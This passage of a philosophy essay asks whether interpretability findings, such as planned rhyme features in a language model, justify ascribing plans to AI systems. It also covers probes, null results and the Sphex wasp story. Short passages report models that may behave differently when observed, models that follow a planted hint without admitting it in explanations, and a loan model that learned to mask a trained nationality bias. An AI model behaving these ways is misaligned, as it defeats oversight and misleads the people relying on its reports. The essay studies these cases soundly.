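The vector fits two of the properties quite well. It makes the model perform a task, which is a directive function of a sort, and it is abstract because it covers many pairs of words. Later work suggests it is less abstract than it first appeared. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that function vectors change when the same task appears as a multiple-choice question instead of an open one. It finds more stable representations of concepts such as "antonym" in other attention heads, but a model can represent the concept correctly there and still give a wrong answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) likewise finds that the components that encode the abstract relation differ from those that drive the behaviour. A researcher who found the two sets of components separately might credit the model with one intention that was both abstract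 and effective, even though no single part of the model was both.

Williams's other candidates are the features for possible end words in Haiku's couplet. They direct the output, become active several words ahead, and constrain the words in between, so he thinks the evidence of planning is fairly strong. He is unsure what "directive function" requires, though. If the function has to be what training selected the feature for, it may matter whether the model was trained to produce text or only to predict the next word in existing text. A feature may also play a more descriptive role while the model is still reading the prompt.

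The features are least like intentions when it comes to commitment. A person can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but someone who has formed an intention has normally settled on one of them. In the model, "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, and both influence the line. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate step draws one at random. Williams suggests, as an illustration, that a model might end the line with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another word in the rest. Williams concludes that the features are like intentions in some respects and unlike them in others, and that a yes-or-no answer may hide more than it shows.

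Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack the kind of agency that can bear commitments, because their operation is fully characterised by probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs. But Keshet's subject is moral responsibility, and a system might plan the end of a line without being morally responsible for it. Describing a system's behaviour as a probabilistic mapping also doesn't rule out a lookahead mechanism that produces that behaviour.

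### Keeping a Plan B

Friedman and Duede think that Williams may have misread the evidence about commitment. People often carry out one plan while keeping another available, and the alternative can affect how they carry out the first. A traveller may pay extra for a refundable train ticket because she might have to drive, yet still be committed to taking the train. Friedman and Duede suggest that a model could similarly be planning to end a line with one word while keeping a second word as a fallback.

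This reply shows that the influence of "habit" doesn't by itself count against a plan to write "rabbit", but it doesn't show that "habit" was a fallback. The traveller ranks the train above the car, which she will take only if something goes wrong with the train. Two candidate words have no such ranking if a random draw picks between them. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku rewrote the line to suit "habit", but suppressing "rabbit" would have made "habit" more likely in either case.

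Researchers could look for a difference by tracking both features through the line. If "habit" is a fallback, its influence should fade once the line is leading towards "rabbit", and recover if an experimenter makes "rabbit" unusable halfway through. Different endings across runs wouldn't settle the question, because the model might still stick to one ending within each run once it had written "like a".

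A blocked route is also a good test of commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman and defines intention as "choice with commitment", says that agents track whether their attempts are succeeding. A robot committed to delivering its parcel should notice that the aisle is blocked and try another route. The engineers could observe this from outside, but they would need to look inside to find out whether it had the second route in mind from the start.

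### Should researchers test behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede's broader objection is that researchers study candidate representations in isolation. They argue that identifying a mental state requires observing what the system does across many contexts, because different states can look alike in any one context. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A climber who doesn't believe a rope is weak may still accept that it is and use a second one. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation, since acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't easily detect that difference.

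A 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues gives an example. Some fish produce weak electric fields and adjust them to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that signals this broad were mainly used for communication, and that signals from prey reached a smaller area of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

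For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training or standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the amount of earlier conversation the model can use. They want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capacity in question. A newly blocked aisle is a much more severe test of planning than a thousand deliveries along a clear aisle, which a memorised routine would pass.

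This is a strong case against inferring a plan from a mechanism alone. The engineers' 0.9 depended on knowing how robots with lookahead behave, and researchers can more easily avoid the circularity problem if they have clear behavioural hypotheses before naming features. It is also a reason to be careful about generalising, because a mechanism that operates in one context may not operate in the next. Cruz found that Leela's lookahead varied greatly between positions.

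Mechanism evidence can still be informative despite this case. In the fish example, the scientists used behaviour to decide where to look, and they learned something by looking. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability may produce important results, though they doubt that these will be the largest part of the story. They also concede that a system's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue. But the engineers' signal helped to fill that gap when nobody had blocked an aisle. Knowing how a system chose its actions in tested contexts can give some reason to expect the same behaviour, or different behaviour, in an untested one.

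Friedman and Duede mention that behavioural tests are especially vulnerable when a system changes its behaviour because it detects that someone is observing it. More tests of the same kind may then produce the same misleading result. Internal evidence might show that the system distinguishes tests from ordinary use and chooses differently as a result, although researchers would still have to check that interpretation against what the system does.

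Their argument also doesn't count against the representationalist's position. They recommend studying behaviour to decide when to trust language models and how to steer them, and they say researchers can do much of this while setting aside whether the models have mental states. A representationalist can accept all of this advice about which experiments to run first and still hold that a robot with a stored detour for every aisle isn't planning its route, however well it navigates the aisles.

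## Should finding no lookahead mechanism, or a different one, weaken it?

Suppose the warehouse engineers change the activity that seems to represent the last turn of the route, and the robot's first turn stays the same. This null result may mean that the robot doesn't look ahead, or that it does and they changed the wrong activity. If they then traced its turns to a file of stored routes, they would have found a rival mechanism, which produces the behaviour without lookahead. Unlike the null result, which may only reflect a poor search, this would be a discovery about the robot.

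### What a failed search is worth

The engineers again start by giving lookahead and a memorised routine a probability of 0.5 each. Their method produces a signal 80 per cent of the time if the robot looks ahead and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. It therefore produces no signal 20 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. When no signal appears, Bayes' rule gives

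P(lookahead | no signal) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

If the method detected lookahead only 30 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give 0.44, and the engineers would have learned very little. The table also shows their forecast that the robot will find its way round a blocked aisle. The last row covers the probe that could often read the last turn even from a robot with a memorised route.

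| Search that finds nothing | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability of lookahead | Forecast for a blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search yet | – | – | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Changing the last turn | 80% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Changing the last turn, less sensitive method | 30% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Probing for the last turn | 80% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The probe detects lookahead as often as the best method does, but its failure is weaker evidence against lookahead, because it would usually give a positive result on a memorised route too. So the engineers need to know how often it gives a positive result with lookahead and how often with a memorised route before they can say how strongly a null result counts against lookahead.

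Researchers could estimate the detection rate by testing the method on robots built to look ahead. But a trained network may encode its route quite differently from a programmed robot, so a method that works on one may miss the other. For language models, nobody has a good set of known planners to test on. Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. If Haiku planned every ending, their method detects a plan only half the time. With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, a null result on one poem would then lower the probability that Haiku had planned its ending only from 0.5 to 0.36.

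Researchers can estimate a method's false alarm rate by applying it where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects some results of this kind. Early probes recovered linguistic information surprisingly well from randomised representations, and a 2025 proof showed that methods for matching a network to a simpler algorithm can, in general, "explain" random networks. Probes can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies their target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which may be picking up how common each word is.

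Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gives a detailed example of such a check. Eftekharizadeh put a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though they rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the sentence still influenced the computation behind the explanation. In the most promising case, shifting the model's activity along a direction that predicted the expert's answer had a clear effect. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect.

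Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the influence is "not established" for the places, measurements and strengths of intervention tested. The sentence about the expert changed answers more than the alternatives tried in a pilot, so it would be hard to attribute a null result to a weak cue.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the limit more formally. If a probe gives different readings for two internal states, the states must differ, but they may still differ if the readings are the same, unless the probe loses no information about them. For example, a probe that detects only which half of the warehouse a robot is heading for can't show that the robot treats two doors in that half alike.

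Several null results can be stronger evidence against lookahead than one. Suppose two independent searches each detect lookahead 30 per cent of the time when it is present and report it 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. If both find nothing, the probability of lookahead falls from 0.5 to 0.38. But if both searches use the same set of features, they may miss lookahead for the same reason, and the second null result then adds little evidence.

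If the robot has already got round 18 of 20 blocked aisles, and the only alternative to lookahead is a set of stored detours, finding no lookahead mechanism leaves the forecast at 0.9, just as finding one did. Only a representationalist who thinks that planning requires lookahead gains a reason to doubt the ascription.

### Searching for the wrong thing

Researchers may also fail to find a plan inside a system because the plan has no separate internal counterpart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes Dennett's approach to belief and allows that an intentional description might fit a system well even if the system has no easily accessible internal representations that match it. The paper's example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent who notices this habit can predict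 the program's moves from it. But the program may find each discovered attack through a fresh search of possible continuations, without representing discovered attacks in general.

The lack of a matching feature is therefore poor evidence against lookahead, as with Dennett's wandering queen. It would be better to test whether changing a chess program's evaluation of the later capture changes the pawn move than to search the program for a "trap the bishop" feature.

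The paper describes this exact mechanism as fairly implausible for language models, but suggests that a model that reasoned at length in its internal activity, instead of in words, might work somewhat similarly.

### The grammar module that sits idle

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that detecting an internal representation with interpretability methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mental state. They believe that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and goals, and they don't want this conclusion to depend on what researchers find inside it.

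Cappelen and Dever's argument against necessity starts with grammar. Linguists describe speakers as following complex rules that the speakers themselves can't state. A speaker's brain might contain a "Chomsky module" that computes these rules for every sentence. But the module might instead sit idle during conversation, while a jumble of shortcuts produces her sentences, perhaps by swapping words in remembered ones. In quiet moments, the module checks what the shortcuts produce, and the brain corrects any shortcuts that break the rules. Cappelen and Dever think this speaker still follows the rules, although someone who examined her brain as she spoke would find only shortcuts.

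They then replace the module with something outside her head. A linguist could correct her, or she could learn from a community whose collective practice conforms to the rules. They argue that if rule-following can depend on something outside the speaker, reasoning can too. So researchers who find no logical steps inside a language model shouldn't conclude that it isn't reasoning.

To argue against sufficiency, they imagine researchers who find the image that most strongly activates part of a network and describe it as a dog's snout. The description comes from the researchers, and something more is needed to make the network's state *about* snouts. They add that if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

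Both points are reasonable, but the findings are still relevant. A positive pregnancy test is neither necessary nor sufficient for pregnancy, yet it is good evidence of it. Cappelen and Dever allow that data from inside a model, combined with philosophical argument, might support conclusions about thought. Such data also has a role in their own method. When Claude works out that a race between four people with exactly one two-way tie has 36 possible results, they take the correct answer as a sign of reasoning unless there is evidence to the contrary. They mention that someone could answer correctly by memorising answers in advance, and looking inside the model is one way to find out whether that happened. Millière and Buckner are more optimistic about this kind of evidence, and recommend it alongside careful behavioural experiments when a model may be right for the wrong reasons.

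The Chomsky module also helps less with plans than with rules. A network trained on the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish has something like the external module, because Stockfish produced those evaluations by searching, and they shaped the network's shortcuts. By analogy with the speaker, we might say that choosing moves by these shortcuts is the network's way of looking ahead. But a rule can apply to a speaker because her community follows it, whereas a chess pupil doesn't plan to win a bishop just because her teacher does. If the pupil pushes the pawn as the teacher trained her to, with no idea of what follows, we would say that the teacher saw the capture coming. The example gives researchers a good reason to look for a plan at an earlier time or in another system, but much less reason to say that the pupil has one.

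### When the engineers find something else

Finding a rival mechanism is stronger evidence against a plan than finding no lookahead mechanism, because a rival mechanism explains how the system produced its behaviour. But it is easy to conclude too much from one. Cappelen and Dever complain about critics who describe how language models work and then add the word "just", as in "just autocomplete". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, "the robot follows stored routes" doesn't imply that it has no plan unless someone can explain why the two are incompatible.

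The rival mechanism may also be only part of the whole, or may be temporary. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and later, often abruptly, begins to handle new ones. The network often becomes internally simpler as this happens, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised cases with a general method. Engineers who inspected the robot halfway through training might find a table of routes that it would no longer use by the time it reached the warehouse.

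#### A stored table

Suppose the engineers find that the robot stores a complete list of routes and detours and looks up its next turn at every junction. If the robot computed the list overnight by comparing routes, the engineers should say that it planned then, rather than at each junction. If a separate program computed the list and the engineers copied it across, they should ascribe the planning to that program, just as we credit the grandmasters when Jones relays their moves. If the list came from trial and error, and nothing ever represented a route before the robot took it, a representationalist should withdraw the ascription.

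Everyone should narrow the ascription if the list has gaps, for example if it covers each blocked aisle but no pair of them. Real systems probably rely on lookup only in part. Millière and Buckner note that language models repeat some training text word for word but also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they aren't literally lookup tables. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also allows for strategies that rely on lookup to different degrees.

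#### A bundle of heuristics

The robot might instead follow a few dozen habits, such as turning towards the brighter end of an aisle and taking the next left when something is in the way. These habits usually take it to the door in this warehouse. The natural response is then to narrow the ascription. It may be safe to say that the robot will get to the door from anywhere in this building, but not that it will find the door in a new one.

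The deception paper gives a good example of how to detect such habits from behaviour alone. A dog whines at the back door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, a learned response is the better explanation. The paper also describes a language model trained to assess loan applications, with rewards for favouring certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The paper considers a simple reflex more likely than a plan to conceal the bias, because the training was so narrow.

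Some habits contain a little lookahead. A rule against entering an aisle whose far end is blocked might work by representing the far end before the robot turns. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses a view on which some mental states require little, so a system can have them even if it lacks many of the capacities that usually accompany them. On such a view, the robot could plan one junction ahead without planning its whole route.

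#### Step-by-step improvisation

Finally, the robot might represent the loading door all along but choose each turn only when it reaches the junction, by picking the aisle that points most directly towards the door. It would then have a goal but no route, so the engineers should withdraw the claim that it planned the route and keep the claim that it is trying to reach the door. They should also expect it to enter dead ends that point towards the door.

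The ascription for Gemma's couplet needs a similar correction. If the model selected "habit" only when it reached the end of the line, it didn't prepare the line for that word, but it may still have chosen the word because it rhymed. The ascription should then cover only this later, much smaller choice.

The table shows what each view implies for the claim that the robot planned its route to the door.

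| Mechanism | Instrumentalist reading | Real-patterns reading | Representationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Keep the claim wherever the table has entries | Keep it if it gives a compact description of the robot's steps | Credit whatever computed the routes, at the time it did so |
| Bundle of heuristics | Narrow it to places where the habits work | Keep it and treat the habits' mistakes as noise, unless there are too many | Withdraw it, except for any short stretches that the robot looks ahead over |
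| Improvisation | Use the goal alone if that predicts the dead ends better | Prefer the goal alone if adding a route saves no bits | Withdraw the route but keep the goal |

### The wasp and the cricket

The most famous refutation of a plan ascription in this literature was made without examining the animal's internal mechanisms. In 1963, Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, described how a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* provides for her young. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. She seems to be checking that the burrow is safe before she stores the food.

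If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside her burrow, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In Wooldridge's account, one experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. If she were checking the burrow as part of a plan, once should have been enough. Dennett first used the story in 1973, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

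In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did the experiment and published the result in 1879. He also reported that wasps in another colony learned after a few trials to drag the cricket straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on an American wasp, which also dragged its prey straight in after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's story.

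The most systematic test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey up to fifteen times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve went back into the nest every time, ten broke the pattern and dragged the prey in from where she had put it, and five gave up looking for it. The remaining four didn't finish, for other reasons.

Walter Teschner later observed that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. A wasp that goes in to turn round has a reason to go in every time. We should therefore expect the repetition if she plans to turn round, even though it would count against a plan to inspect the burrow. But the repetition doesn't show that she plans to turn round, since evolution could have built in the whole sequence.

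Other behaviour supports the original ascription, at least for a related species that visits its nests over several days. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced this species' burrows with plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. After inspecting a nest, the wasp adjusted how much food she brought, and the adjustment sometimes lasted into the next day. On a steep slope, where caterpillars tend to slide away, one of Teschner's wasps failed six times, then gripped her caterpillar in the middle and braked it with her legs while she turned. We expect a planner to change methods when the usual one fails, though this was only one wasp.

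Even if a wasp did repeat herself forty times, that would not prove she had no plan. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating odd or poor performance as proof that a mind is missing, since children and adults perform oddly too. A man who goes back six times to check that the stove is off may still be planning to leave the house. The wasp's repetition would show that describing her as remembering what she has just checked leads to bad predictions.

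Keijzer suggests that the story has lasted because it triggers a basic human response. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally seemed alive no longer did when viewers controlled the display. The experimenter with the cricket appears to have complete control of the wasp, so the wasp stops looking like an agent. If that is right, a researcher who can make a model end its line with "green" by changing a few numbers may also feel that the model has no plans of its own, even though the couplet experiment required exactly this kind of control to produce evidence for lookahead.

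### Would the mechanism matter if nothing ever went wrong?

Observing behavior was enough to refute both the simple story about the wasp's inspection and the claim that all such wasps are rigid. So perhaps evidence about mechanism can overrule the ascription of a plan only by predicting failures like hers. For example, someone who had found a circuit that sent the wasp inside whenever she put prey on the threshold would have known to test her by moving the prey while she was inside.

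Evidence about mechanism often weakens the ascription of a plan in this way, and it is useful even if nobody runs the behavioural test. Engineers who find gaps in the table can stop relying on the robot to get past two blocked aisles before it ever meets them. An interpretationist can accept this use of the evidence, because the discovery overrules the ascription by supporting a claim about behaviour that further tests could confirm.

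Some claims about plans are claims about the process behind the behavior, and evidence about mechanism can overrule these directly, whichever reading of the intentional stance is correct. If an engineer says that the robot had settled on its whole route before it left the charging bay, and the robot in fact chooses each turn at the junction, she is wrong even if it never enters a dead end. People often make such claims without noticing, for instance when they say that a poet saw the last word coming or that a player had worked out the capture before pushing the pawn.

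The bare claim that the robot has a plan is harder to assess. If the robot's table has no gaps and the robot never makes a mistake that a planner wouldn't, there is no failure left to predict. Only someone who already thinks planning requires lookahead will withdraw the ascription.

The robot's internals may not settle whether to credit the plan to another agent. Crediting the grandmasters with Jones's plan still involves a prediction, that Jones's play would collapse if one of them left the room, but a finished table needs no further help from whoever made it. Two robots could contain identical tables, although a route planner computed one and the other came from years of trial and error. To learn whether anyone planned those routes, the engineers would have to find out where each table came from.
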